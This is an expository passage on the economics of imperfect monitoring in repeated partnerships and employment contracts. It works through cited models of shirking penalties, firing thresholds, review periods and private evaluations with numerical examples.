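*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies how imperfect monitoring limits cooperation, in a setting that gives a short formula for the loss. Two partners work together repeatedly, and both see the results but neither sees the other's effort. Each gets π per period if both work. A partner who shirks for one period gains g. If cooperation breaks down, both get zero from then on.

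A bad signal arrives with probability p if both partners work and with a higher probability q if one shirks, so the likelihood ratio is ℓ = q/p. Let K be the present value of each partner's expected loss when a bad signal arrives. The partners can make K smaller than the full value of the partnership by using a lottery after each bad signal to decide whether to end cooperation.

A shirker gains g but raises the probability of losing K from p to q. Shirking does not pay if

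(q − p)K ≥ g.

A larger K than necessary only adds to the damage, so the best choice is K = g/(q − p). But partners who work also get bad signals, with probability p. On average, each of them loses

pK = pg/(q − p) = g/(ℓ − 1)

per period. Let V be the total value of the partnership to each partner, and δ the value today of a dollar next period. Then V = π + δV − pK, so the average payoff per period, v = (1 − δ)V, is

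v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

Suppose π = 2, g = 1, and bad signals occur 10% of the time under work and 30% under shirking, so ℓ = 30/10 = 3. Shirking raises the chance of incurring the penalty K by 20 percentage points, so K must be 5 to offset the gain of 1 from shirking. Even if neither partner ever shirks, they incur the penalty 10% of the time, which lowers their expected payoff by 0.5 per period, from 2 under full cooperation to 1.5, a loss of a quarter.

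| Bad signals if both work | Bad signals if one shirks | ℓ | Penalty needed | Loss per period | Payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 21 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 50 | 5.00 | Cooperation impossible |

Shirking adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a bad signal in each of the first three rows, so the same penalty deters it. The loss differs by a factor of 30 because working partners incur that penalty at very different rates. In the last row, any penalty large enough to deter shirking would reduce working partners' payoffs by at least 5 per period, more than the 2 they gain from cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperation requires ℓ to be above 1.5.

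### Why patience does not remove the loss

The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula. A more patient partner fears the end of the partnership more, so the partners can end it after a smaller share of bad signals. With δ = 0.9 and ℓ = 3, the partnership is worth 15 to each partner, and they must end it after about 37% of bad signals. With δ = 0.99, it is worth 150, and ending it after 3.4% of bad signals is enough. The partnership then lasts about 300 periods on average instead of 27, but each partner loses ten times as much when it ends, so the average loss is still 0.5 per period.

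Patience matters up to a point. If δ is below about 0.77, even ending the partnership after every bad signal is too weak a threat, and the partners cannot cooperate at all. This fits the finding of Pearce and colleagues that a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation. But once cooperation is possible, only a higher ℓ reduces the loss. Partners can sometimes raise ℓ by letting results accumulate before they react, which changes the evidence they react to.

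Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, had already found a partnership in which inefficiency persists no matter how patient the partners are. Each partner chooses an effort level, and their joint project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, capped at 1. Each partner gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses 2.8a² from exerting effort a.

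If the partners meet only once, each chooses an effort of 0.18 and expects a payoff of 0.268. Both would be better off with an effort of 0.357, which would raise each partner's expected payoff to 0.357. Radner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of the repeated game gives the partners more than 0.30 on average as long as they discount the future at all. If they did not discount it, they could reach full efficiency. The proof covers a narrow range of effort costs, with a cost coefficient between about 2.79 and 3.

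The partners could try to sustain the efficient effort by punishing failures. Since half of the benefit of each partner's effort goes to the other, a failure would have to reduce each partner's future payoffs by an additional 1. But even at the efficient effort, the project fails 28.6% of the time, so the punishments would reduce each partner's payoff by 0.286 per period, to only 0.071. This is far less than they would get without cooperating.

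In the best equilibrium, each partner instead chooses an effort of 0.5, which guarantees success. A failure would prove that someone had shirked, and the partners would stop cooperating forever. No failure occurs, so the partners never punish anyone by mistake. They lose value by overworking, since an effort of 0.5 reduces each partner's payoff by 0.7, to 0.30.

Neither result limits every possible strategy. The formula for v assumes that both partners react to public results in the same way. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, studied a version of the Radner, Myerson and Maskin game with discrete effort levels and found an equilibrium that beats the best symmetric equilibrium in which strategies depend only on public results. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes make better use of information if their strategies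 also depend on their own past actions, which the other players cannot see.

### When a penalty transfers value instead of destroying it

The partners lose so much because a bad signal does not show who shirked, so the penalty hurts both. With a principal and an agent, only the agent's effort is in doubt. Radner and colleagues explain that the parties can then offset each change in the agent's future payoff with an opposite change in the principal's. A bad result lowers what the principal owes the agent, a good result raises it, and their combined payoff stays the same. Radner showed in 1985 that repeated principal-agent relationships can come close to full efficiency when both parties are patient enough.

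The formula g/(ℓ − 1) therefore overstates the loss whenever the principal can adjust pay. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract, most bad results only reduce the agent's promised value, and the agent is fired when that value can't be reduced any further. The four-premise argument still applies to those firings, but patient parties can make them rare enough that the loss from them is small.

The formula fits better when the principal pays a fixed wage and can only keep or fire the agent. If π is the agent's gain from the job per period, an agent who works under the threat of mistaken dismissal keeps π − g/(ℓ − 1) of it. The formula does not measure the principal's loss, which may be close to zero if a replacement is easy to find. The fired agents then bear nearly all the loss from the errors.

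Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show how much a separate signal for each player helps. In their example, two players each get 1 per period if both cooperate, and each player's signal matches that player's action with a fixed probability. At 60% accuracy, their upper limit on the average payoff is 0.87 for δ = 0.9 and 0.99 for δ = 0.99. They also prove that sufficiently patient players can get close to full cooperation in games with separate public signals, provided that no signal is too rare. The players can do this because they can shift future payoffs from one to the other instead of giving up cooperation altogether.

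Penalties that hit everyone become even less useful as groups grow. According to *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), groups that rely on such penalties need patience that rises exponentially with the number of members. The paper cites Quebec's maple syrup federation, which has more than 7,000 producers but does not need to threaten a general price war because it monitors individual sales and can seize the syrup of a producer who breaks the rules.

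### Could extreme penalties make the errors disappear?

If a large enough ℓ makes the loss negligible, the principal could try to punish only results so bad that a hard-working agent would almost never produce them. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, first circulated in 1975) gave conditions under which such contracts come arbitrarily close to the outcome with visible effort.

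The idea works when output follows a bell curve. Suppose shirking lowers average output by one standard deviation and raises the agent's utility by 1. The principal imposes a utility penalty on the agent whenever output falls below a cutoff.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below a worker's average | Workers below it | Shirkers below it | ℓ | Penalty needed | Loss to a worker per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
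| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 | 759 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 | about 32,000 | 0.01 |

As the cutoff falls, ℓ grows without limit, and both the error rate and the loss shrink toward zero. But the penalty must grow much faster than ℓ. Stole states the result for cases where "unlimited punishments are possible", and Holmström's account requires that the agent's utility have no lower bound.

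Limited liability rules this out by capping the penalty at dismissal. Suppose dismissal lowers the agent's payoff by 10. The principal can then set the cutoff no lower than about 2.2 standard deviations below the average for agents who work. About 1.4% of these agents fall below it at each review, so about half of those who always work would lose their jobs within 50 reviews.

Patience reduces the loss in this case, because a more patient agent values the job more and the principal can use a lower cutoff. The improvement is slow, though, because moving the cutoff from 2 to 3 standard deviations requires the agent to value the job more than six times as much. With a signal that can only be good or bad, ℓ has a fixed upper limit and patience brings no such improvement.

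*A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capped penalties in contracts with a fixed end date. In its model, a bad shock early in the contract can still push the agent's promised value low enough to cause inefficient termination, and the principal has to guard against this.

Holmström calls Mirrlees's example "extremely unrealistic" and also distrusts such cutoffs because they rely on the agent choosing his effort once, without seeing how things are going. A salesperson who can follow her own sales during the month may stop trying once she has passed the target, or delay sales until the next month if she has no hope of reaching it.

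Extreme cutoffs also depend on the bell curve being accurate far from the average. Suppose that in one period out of 1,000, a disaster such as a fire ruins the result whether or not the agent worked. At a cutoff of 4 standard deviations, about 0.10% of workers and 0.23% of shirkers then fall below it, so ℓ drops from 43 to 2.3. A principal who fires agents only after the very worst results would mostly be reacting to disasters. At 3 standard deviations, ℓ is still about 10.

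## When agents differ in ability as well as effort

If all agents work and are equally able, the principal's only possible mistake is to fire someone who deserved to stay. If some agents are less able than others, or some shirk despite the threat of being fired, the principal can also mistakenly keep an agent who shirked but was lucky, or one who did his best but was not able enough to be worth keeping.

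### One threshold, two errors

Suppose an agent's record is the total profit he has brought in, after his pay. A good agent's record rises by 1 a year on average, and a bad agent's falls by 0.5. Luck makes each year's result vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. A good agent therefore loses money in 31% of years and a bad agent makes money in 40%, so one year's result is weak evidence of ability.

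The principal fires an agent the first time his record falls x below its starting point. For an agent whose record drifts at m a year, the probability that this happens by time T is

Φ((−x − mT)/(2√T)) + exp(−mx/2) Φ((−x + mT)/(2√T)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The first term is the chance that the record would be below the threshold at time T. The second covers records that would touch the threshold earlier but be back above it by then.

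For a good agent with x = 2 and T = 2, the terms are 0.079 and 0.184, so the principal fires 26% of good agents within two years. About 70% of those fired would have recovered by the end of the second year. For a bad agent, the terms are 0.362 and 0.238, so the principal fires 60%.

| Threshold, below the starting point | Good agents fired within two years | Bad agents still employed after two years |
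|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 19% |
| 2 | 26% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 59% |
| 4 | 5% | 75% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. More time helps with bad agents, because their records drift downward and eventually reach any threshold. Only 37% of good agents ever reach a threshold of 2, because the others build up a lead too large for bad luck to erase. Good agents have no such protection in DeMarzo and Sannikov's cash-flow contract, because payments stop their promised value from growing.

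The calculation is the same if the agents with falling records are able but shirking. The principal can tell from the record only that results are poor, and needs other evidence to tell whether the cause is low ability or low effort.

### How many of the fired agents were good

The probability that a fired agent was good also depends on how common good agents are, so the table alone does not show it. Suppose the principal hires 100 agents, 80 of them good, and sets the threshold at 2. Within two years the principal fires 21 good agents and 12 bad ones, so 64% of the fired agents were good.

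In general, if a fraction g of agents are good and the principal fires a fraction F₁ of good agents and F₀ of bad ones, Bayes' rule gives the share of good agents among the fired as

gF₁ / (gF₁ + (1 − g)F₀).

| Good agents among those hired | Good among the fired, threshold 2 | Good among the fired, threshold 4 | Bad among those kept, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 50% | 30% | 17% | 35% |
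| 80% | 64% | 44% | 12% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 6% |

If a firm hires well, most of the people it fires will be good, even if its threshold is no harsher than other firms'. If it hires badly, few of the people it fires will be good, but many of those it keeps will be bad. So neither the share of good people among those fired nor the share of bad people among those kept is, on its own, a fair measure of how well the firm has set its threshold.

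### Firing on the forecast alone

A principal who cared only about future results would not use the same threshold for every pool of agents. Ekström and Tolonen-Weckström (2024), in *Hiring and firing*, worked out the best rule for an employer who pays a fixed salary c and learns an employee's capacity from noisy revenue. Capacity is either high (μ₁) or low (μ₀), and only a high-capacity employee earns more than the salary. Effort plays no role. The employer should fire the employee when the probability of high capacity falls to

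b = −(c − μ₀)γ / (μ₁ − c − (μ₁ − μ₀)γ),

where γ is the negative solution of γ² − γ − 2r/ω² = 0, r is the discount rate, and ω is the gap between the two capacities divided by the volatility of revenue.

In one example, the employee's capacity is either 1.7 or 1.4 and the salary is 1.5. The employer expects to lose money whenever the probability of high capacity is below one third, but should not fire the employee until it has fallen to one sixth. The employer accepts an expected loss between these two probabilities because the employee may still have high capacity, and firing him would end the chance of finding out.

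With the good and bad agents above and a discount rate of 10%, the formula gives 9.8%. The record at which the principal becomes this pessimistic depends on the share of good agents in the pool. This threshold starts 5.9 below the agent's starting point if half of all agents are good, 9.6 below if 80% are, and 2.2 below if only 20% are. In each case it then rises by 0.25 a year, because a good agent's record should improve over time, so a flat record becomes stronger evidence that the agent is bad.

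Under this rule, 9.8% of fired agents are good whatever the pool, because the principal fires each agent when that agent's chance of being good is exactly 9.8%. With a fixed threshold on the record, the share ranges from 10% to 80% depending on the pool, as in the table above.

The principal waits this long to dismiss an agent partly because the principal gets nothing afterward. A principal who could easily hire a promising replacement would dismiss an agent sooner.

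### What incentives require of the same threshold

Now suppose a good agent can shirk, which reduces the drift of his record from 1 to 0. With the threshold at 2, shirking for both years raises his chance of losing the job from 26% to 48%, an increase of 22 percentage points. With the threshold at 4, the increase is 11 points, and at 6 it is less than 3. If the job is worth five times what he gains by shirking, he will work only if shirking adds at least 20 points. The principal can then use a threshold of 2 but not 4. If the job is worth ten times the gain, a threshold of 4 is enough. (A real agent could also adjust his effort as his record changed, which this comparison leaves out.)

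The threshold needed for incentives therefore depends on the value of the job and the temptation to shirk, while the best threshold for selection depends on how common good agents are and how good the alternatives to the current agent are. The two thresholds need not be equal. In this example, they are close when 20% of agents are good and far apart when 80% are.

The gap matters most when a large share of the pool is good. If 80% of agents are good and the principal fires anyone whose record reaches −2 to keep them working, each agent fired in the first two years is still more than 60% likely to be good. The principal could expect him to bring in more than 0.4 a year if he stayed and worked. As in the two-period example, the principal has to carry out a threat that both parties would by then prefer to drop.

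The same problem arises in elections. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasted selecting good types with sanctioning poor performance. A voter who looks ahead will re-elect an incumbent after a poor term if he still seems likely to do better than the challenger, and an incumbent who expects this has less reason to work. The conflict is milder if the "good" politicians are those who never shirk, because a poor record is then a reason to replace the incumbent both to punish him and to select a better type.

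Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that when a principal can learn about an agent's performance more easily, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats of dismissal, which weakens incentives. A principal who finds out that a failure was bad luck, or that the agent who failed is unusually able, will want to keep him. The extra information improves selection but makes the threat less believable.

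### Retention rules without commitment

Differences in ability can also make the threat of termination easier to believe, because a principal whose opinion of an agent has fallen far enough will want to replace him even if she never promised to.

Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, studied a long-lived principal who employs a series of short-lived agents differing in ability as well as effort. The principal can influence the agents only by deciding whom to retain, and cannot commit to a retention rule in advance. They found equilibria in which the principal keeps only agents whose results exceed a cutoff, and better agents choose better actions.

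Agents of any given type are more productive when the principal is unsure of their type than when everyone is known to be of that type. They work to build a reputation as well as to keep their jobs. But except in cases that Banks and Sundaram call uninteresting, the principal does not gain from the uncertainty, because the extra effort comes with the risk of hiring a worse agent.

They also found that a retained agent's productivity declines over time, though retained agents are still more productive on average than untried ones. Productivity probably declines because a short-lived agent has less future employment to lose after each period in the job. A principal may therefore be right to keep a veteran whose results are slipping, since the veteran should be compared with an untried newcomer rather than with his own best years.

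The importance of selection depends on how well incentives work. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models elections in which some politicians always exert effort and others are opportunists who may shirk. When conditions favor incentives, some equilibria have sustained effort and others have some shirking even in the long run. When conditions are unfavorable, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and selection matters more than incentives. Kartik and colleagues find that good long-run outcomes are attainable in both cases.

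Strong incentives can hinder selection, however, because a bad agent under enough pressure behaves like a good one. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) examines an employer who keeps a new agent on probation and chooses how intensively to test him. The employer can test for good work, which leads to permanent employment, or for misconduct, which leads to dismissal. A bad agent can imitate a good one at a cost of c a year, and if he does, the employer cannot use the test to tell them apart.

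Let H be what permanent employment is worth to the bad agent, F what dismissal is worth, and V what he can expect from continuing on probation without imitating. Let λ_G be the yearly rate at which the test recognizes good work, and λ_B the rate at which it detects misconduct. Imitation brings a chance of permanent employment and removes the risk of dismissal, so the bad agent refrains from it only if

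λ_G(H − V) + λ_B(V − F) ≤ c.

Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget. Suppose H is 5, F is −5, V is currently 0 and c is 2. An employer who looks only for good work can recognize it at a rate of at most 0.4 a year, so a good agent would wait at least two and a half years on average. If the test were more sensitive, the bad agent would start to imitate the good one, and passing would no longer prove that an agent is good.

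In one model's equilibrium, an employer who uses probation eventually hires only good agents and fires only bad ones, but takes longer to decide. If testing costs too much or bad agents can imitate good ones too easily, the employer decides immediately and risks hiring a bad agent or firing a good one.

The employer in this model wants good agents and does not value effort for its own sake. An employer who did value effort might be glad to have bad agents imitate good ones, and keeping them would do little harm while the pressure to imitate lasted. Making a bad agent permanent would harm the employer, because that pressure would end.

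### When shirking misleads the principal

If the principal is learning about a project's profitability from its results, an agent who shirks both reduces today's output and makes the principal underestimate the project. Suppose the principal attributes one fifth of any shortfall to a lasting decline in profitability. If an agent secretly shirks and produces 10 less than expected, the principal lowers the forecast for each later year by 2. The agent knows that the project is as good as before, so he can produce 2 less than a hard-working agent in each of those years and still meet the forecast. Because results then match the forecast, the principal has no reason to correct it.

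*Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2017) derived the best contract when both parties learn about profitability in this way. Because the agent can exploit the mistaken forecast, he receives an *information rent*, a payoff he gets from knowing something the principal does not. The rent makes shirking more attractive, so the principal wants to keep it small.

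A contract can reduce what the agent gains from causing poor results by ending the project sooner after them, because a low forecast is useful to him only while the project continues. For a young firm that is short of cash, poor performance therefore raises the termination threshold as well as moving the agent closer to it, and a later recovery does not lower the threshold again. In the 2006 model, the threshold was fixed.

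A mature firm has a fixed threshold and pays smooth dividends, using its financial reserves to absorb earnings surprises. DeMarzo and Sannikov's earlier *Learning in Dynamic Incentive Contracts* describes a similar transition. The firm saves cash until it reaches a target that depends on the agent's perceived productivity, then starts paying dividends, and shuts down if it runs out of cash. Once it starts paying dividends, the firm shuts down exactly when it would if the agent's effort were visible. The thresholds for incentives and selection are then the same, so they conflict only in the firm's early years.

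The conflict is also not inevitable whenever ability, effort and learning all matter. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) studied contracts for experimentation in which the agent has private information about his ability, his effort is hidden, and he learns privately whether the project is good. They found that generally only the interaction of these problems rules out an efficient outcome.

### Why long-serving managers may face a lower bar

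In the models so far, the agent's ability was fixed, or the principal learned about the project along with the agent. *Managerial Turnover in a Changing World* (Garrett and Pavan, 2012) considers managers whose productivity changes over time and who see the changes before the board does. Each period, cash flow equals the manager's productivity plus his effort plus noise. The firm can replace him with a new manager of unknown productivity.

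The efficient rule is to keep a manager as long as his current productivity is above a fixed cutoff. In the firm's most profitable contract, the cutoff falls with tenure, so the board keeps a long-serving manager at a level of productivity that would have got him fired earlier in his tenure.

A productive manager could pretend at hiring to be less productive and then produce the expected cash flow with little effort, so the firm must let him earn a rent to discourage this. The firm can reduce that rent by being strict with managers who report low productivity at the start, because pretending then carries a higher risk of dismissal. But a manager's initial advantage fades as conditions change. A threat to fire him ten years later does little to discourage him from pretending at hiring, and the firm may lose a manager who has become productive in the meantime. The firm therefore concentrates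 its strictness in the early years.

Garrett and Pavan also found that the cutoff eventually becomes too low. A new manager also earns a rent, so the firm gets only part of the value of replacing the old one. After a long enough tenure, the firm keeps managers whom an efficient policy would replace. Early in a manager's tenure, it may keep too many or fire too many.

They illustrate this with a firm that operates for two periods. A manager's productivity in the first period is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a fraction γ of it carries over to the second period. Efficiency requires keeping managers with productivity above 0, which is half of them. Solving the example for several values of γ gives the firm's own cutoff:

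| Persistence of productivity, γ | Lowest productivity the firm keeps | Managers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No cutoff | 100% |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 63% |
| 0.845 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 47% |

A new manager creates an expected surplus of 0.5 in the second period, but after paying his rent the firm keeps only 0.17. If γ is 0.5, an incumbent of average productivity is worth 0.28 to the firm, so the firm keeps him and some below-average incumbents. If productivity is fully persistent, the same incumbent is worth only 0.125, so the firm replaces him.

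These retentions are inefficient, but the firm knows how productive the manager is and keeps him because doing so is profitable. In the model, the board acts entirely in the shareholders' interest, although an outsider might mistake the retention for entrenchment, in which a manager has gained influence over the board. Garrett and Pavan suggest that a mandatory retirement age, or a temporary tax incentive after a change of management, could in principle improve efficiency.

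Their result is hard to check with data that show only who loses a job and when. As tenure increases, the cutoff falls for a manager of given productivity, but the mix of managers also changes, so the overall dismissal rate need not fall. A test would also need some measure of each manager's productivity.

The result also depends on managers being able to afford losses, or on pay arranged so that they never bear any. In Garrett and Pavan's contract, bonuses motivate effort, and the board decides whom to keep based on what managers report about their productivity. The board can learn little about productivity from cash flow, since any manager can match another's cash flow by working more or less. Garrett and Pavan note that if managers were short of cash, the firm might again have to commit to firing them after poor results.

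*Dynamic Contracting with Long-Term Consequences* (Vasama 2016) assumes that a manager who works harder also becomes a better match for the firm later on. Under this assumption, the best contract has inefficiently high turnover in the early stages.

### Stopping a project that has fallen behind

A principal may also end a relationship because the project has become unpromising, even though nobody doubts the agent. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a project that pays off only when its progress reaches a target. The agent's hidden effort moves the project forward on average, while random shocks speed it up or set it back. Both parties observe its progress.

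The principal abandons the project when it falls too far behind, because beyond some point the remaining work costs more than finishing is worth. Poor progress here means that more work remains, and is not evidence of low ability or shirking. A principal who could see the agent's effort would also use such a cutoff.

Hidden effort makes the principal give up sooner. To motivate the agent, the principal has to tie his pay to progress, and because the agent is risk-averse, he wants compensation for the risk. This has the same effect as multiplying the cost of effort by 1 + φηrσ², where φ measures the cost of effort, η the agent's risk aversion, r the interest rate and σ the volatility of progress. In one of Bonatti and colleagues' illustrations, this factor is 5, and the project is worth 8 if completed and 3 if abandoned. Solving their equations for this case shows that the principal would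 stop when the project was about 1.34 units short of the target if effort were visible, but stops at about 0.93 units when it is hidden. Some projects that would have succeeded under visible effort are therefore abandoned.

Under one form of the best contract, the principal pays the agent continuously for his effort, the risk he bears and any unexpected progress, and charges him for setbacks. The agent is always indifferent between staying and leaving, so stopping the project does not punish him. The principal has no reason to regret the cutoff either, so neither party has to commit to it in advance.

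This works because the agent can save, borrow and pay for setbacks as they occur. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's 2006 model, the agent has limited liability and cannot do this, so the principal has to use the loss of the job as a penalty.

If the principal can start again with a different approach, the cutoff is higher still, because a fresh attempt is worth more than the abandoned project's salvage value. Bonatti and colleagues give the examples of restarted clinical trials and early-stage AI models that developers retrain from scratch after poor performance. Hidden effort makes the principal restart too readily when a new attempt would begin close to the target, because restarting saves expensive effort. It may also make the principal stay too long with a failing approach when a new attempt would begin far from the target.

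## How long to let evidence accumulate before judging

A shop owner learns almost nothing about the manager's effort from one bad day, but much more from a bad year. Waiting improves the evidence, but it also makes the threat of dismissal more distant.

### Reviews with a margin for bad luck

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, described a simple way to use accumulated results. The agent's task succeeds or fails each period, and the chance of success depends on his hidden effort. The principal pays a fixed wage throughout a *review period* and then counts the successes. If the agent has met a quota, a new review period begins with a clean record. Otherwise, the parties first go through a penalty phase, in which pay depends on each result and the agent exerts less effort, as in a one-period relationship.

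The quota is the average number of successes for a working agent, minus a margin for bad luck. Suppose, as in the two-period example, that a working agent succeeds 80% of the time and a shirking agent 50%. Over R periods, a working agent averages 0.8R successes, which is 0.3R more than a shirking agent. The standard deviation of the working agent's total is only 0.4√R, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Making the review four times as long therefore quadruples the gap between working and shirking but only doubles the standard deviation. In a long review, the principal can set a margin that is large relative to the standard deviation but small relative to the gap.

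The table uses a margin of R^(3/4)/4.

| Periods in the review | Average successes if the agent works | Margin | Working agents who fail | Share of periods he could shirk and still average the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.8 | 2 | 8% | 42% |
| 81 | 64.8 | 6.75 | 4% | 28% |
| 256 | 204.8 | 16 | 0.7% | 21% |
| 625 | 500 | 31.25 | 0.1% | 17% |

Radner's proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, by which the chance that a total differs from its average by more than some margin is at most the variance divided by the square of the margin. The variance grows in proportion to the review length R. If the margin grows faster than √R, the chance that a working agent fails the review shrinks to zero. If the margin also grows more slowly than R, the shirking it permits becomes a negligible share of the review.

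Long reviews work only if the agent is patient, because the penalty comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per period, an agent starting a 16-period review discounts a loss at the end to 85% of its full weight, while one starting a 256-period review discounts it to 8%. Radner's result that repeated relationships can come close to full efficiency therefore requires patient parties as well as long reviews.

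Like the salesperson with a monthly target, an agent who can track his results has no reason to work once he has met the quota or can no longer reach it. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty phase longer for larger shortfalls, though he does not know whether this would be the best possible arrangement. Coasting does limited damage in long reviews because the agent has to meet the quota before he can safely coast. In the 625-period review, the quota is 94% of what a working agent would average.

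The principal is also tempted to stop paying the wage when the agent has met the quota and is about to coast. In Radner's arrangement, the agent would respond with a penalty phase of his own, so neither party needs a binding contract.

### One penalty for several periods

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that delay can help even over a few periods. In their partnership model, noise lowers each partner's payoff by g/(ℓ − 1) per period when both see every signal as it arrives. If they instead learn the signals only every t periods, and interest rates are low, the loss per period falls to 1/t of its former size, so reporting every four periods leaves 25% of it.

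To see why, suppose the partners incur a penalty K only if all t signals in a report are bad. As before, a bad signal has probability p if both partners work and q if one shirks. If both always work, the chance of a completely bad report is pᵗ. If one partner shirks in a single period, it rises to pᵗ⁻¹q. Shirking does not pay if

pᵗ⁻¹(q − p)K ≥ g.

With the smallest penalty that satisfies this condition, the expected loss from each report is

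pᵗK = pg/(q − p) = g/(ℓ − 1).

This is the same loss as before, but the partners now incur it once every t periods. The next table uses the earlier case with ℓ = 3, in which cooperation is worth 2 per period and shirking gains 1.

| Periods between reports | Penalty needed | Chance of a completely bad report if both work | Loss per period at low interest rates | Highest interest rate at which the partnership is worth enough |
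|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 30% |
| 2 | 50 | 1% | 0.25 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 500 | 0.1% | 0.17 | 0.36% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.125 | 0.04% |

One penalty can deter shirking in all t periods because it is imposed only if all t signals are bad. A partner who shirks once triples the chance of that happening, and shirking a second time triples it again. The second deviation therefore raises the chance of the penalty by more than the first, so a penalty large enough to deter one deviation deters any number.

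This works only if the partners do not see the signals in the meantime. After a single good signal, they would know that the report could not be completely bad, and both would shirk until the next report. If they saw every signal, they would have to renew the threat each period and bear the full loss again.

As t rises, the penalty becomes rarer but grows in the same proportion, so the expected loss from it stays the same. The partners gain because they bear that expected loss less often, not because the test is more accurate. This works only while the partnership is valuable enough for losing it to serve as the penalty, and the last column shows how quickly that requirement becomes a problem.

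### When only the principal sees the results

In many jobs, only the principal judges the results, as when a manager decides how useful an analyst's report was. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs 2007) studies this case, which adds the difficulty that the principal can lie. A principal who could avoid paying a bonus by declaring the work bad would always do so. Any punishment therefore has to hurt the agent without benefiting the principal, which means it has to destroy value.

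The threat of dismissal can motivate the agent without giving the principal a reason to misreport performance. If the wage equals the agent's expected output, the principal makes no profit from the relationship and loses nothing by ending it, so she has no reason to lie. The agent receives the whole surplus and would lose a lot if fired. Fuchs shows that the parties can do no better than a constant wage with no feedback until the principal fires the agent.

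A working paper of the same title, Fuchs (2005), sets out a version with fixed review periods. The principal evaluates the agent every T periods and considers firing him only if every result was bad. The expected cost of motivating the agent through one review is

effort cost × (chance of failure when working) / (increase in the chance of success from working),

whatever the length of the review. With the numbers of the two-period example, this is 1 × 0.2/0.3, or 0.67 per review.

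Suppose each period of work creates a surplus of 3 and the discount factor is 0.995. With a review every period, the job is worth 467 to the agent, and the principal fires a working agent once every 700 periods on average. With a review every four periods, the job is worth 566, and the principal fires him about once every 3,300 periods, which eliminates about four fifths of the mistaken terminations. If no firing were needed, the job would be worth 600.

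A five-period review is impossible with these numbers. Five failures in a row are so unlikely that the agent would have to lose about 2,100 after them, more than the job can be worth. This is why Fuchs describes longer intervals as "preferable but harder to implement".

Such a contract is extremely lenient. Even an agent who always shirked would fail four times in a row in only 6% of reviews. The threat works because the loss is enormous, but a principal who applied the rule to agents who ignored the threat would keep nearly all of them for a long time.

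Starting each review with a clean record is also wasteful unless the parties are very patient. Fuchs shows that a better contract would let old results affect the firing decision indefinitely. But the best contract is hard to calculate, partly because an agent who still has his job can infer something about results he has not seen.

Another problem is that the principal has to be exactly indifferent between firing the agent and keeping him. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2022), in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation*, show that small private changes in what output is worth to the principal eliminate this indifference. The principal would then keep the agent when business looked good and fire him when it looked bad, regardless of his record, so an agent who expected this would not work.

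Bhaskar and colleagues propose that the agent also report on himself. He shirks occasionally at random, and he and the principal simultaneously report what they did or saw. They are more likely to end the relationship if their reports disagree, for instance if the agent reports working and the principal reports a bad result. This gives both a strict incentive to tell the truth. In some versions the agent faces a target that he would probably miss without steady effort, which is closer to an ordinary sales target than a rule that punishes only an unbroken run of failures.

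### When withholding results gains little

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that withholding signals from agents has only a small benefit when the parties are patient and can shift future payoffs between them. In that setting, principals have less reason to withhold signals than Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's result might suggest. Sugaya and Wolitzky compared how quickly the loss from noise disappears as the discount factor δ approaches 1 when everyone sees each signal and when only a principal or mediator sees it.

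With a finite number of possible actions, the loss under public signals shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). Withholding the signals can reduce it further, but at most by a factor proportional to √(−log(1 − δ)), which grows slowly. If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, √(1 − δ) falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while √(−log(1 − δ)) rises only from 2.1 to 3.7.

Letting evidence accumulate helps even less when the parties can choose from a continuous range of actions and small transfers of future payoff barely reduce the total payoff. In models like those of Spear and Srivastava and of Sannikov, the loss is proportional to 1 − δ whether or not the signals are withheld. For a class of standard principal-agent models, withholding them does not even change the leading term of the loss.

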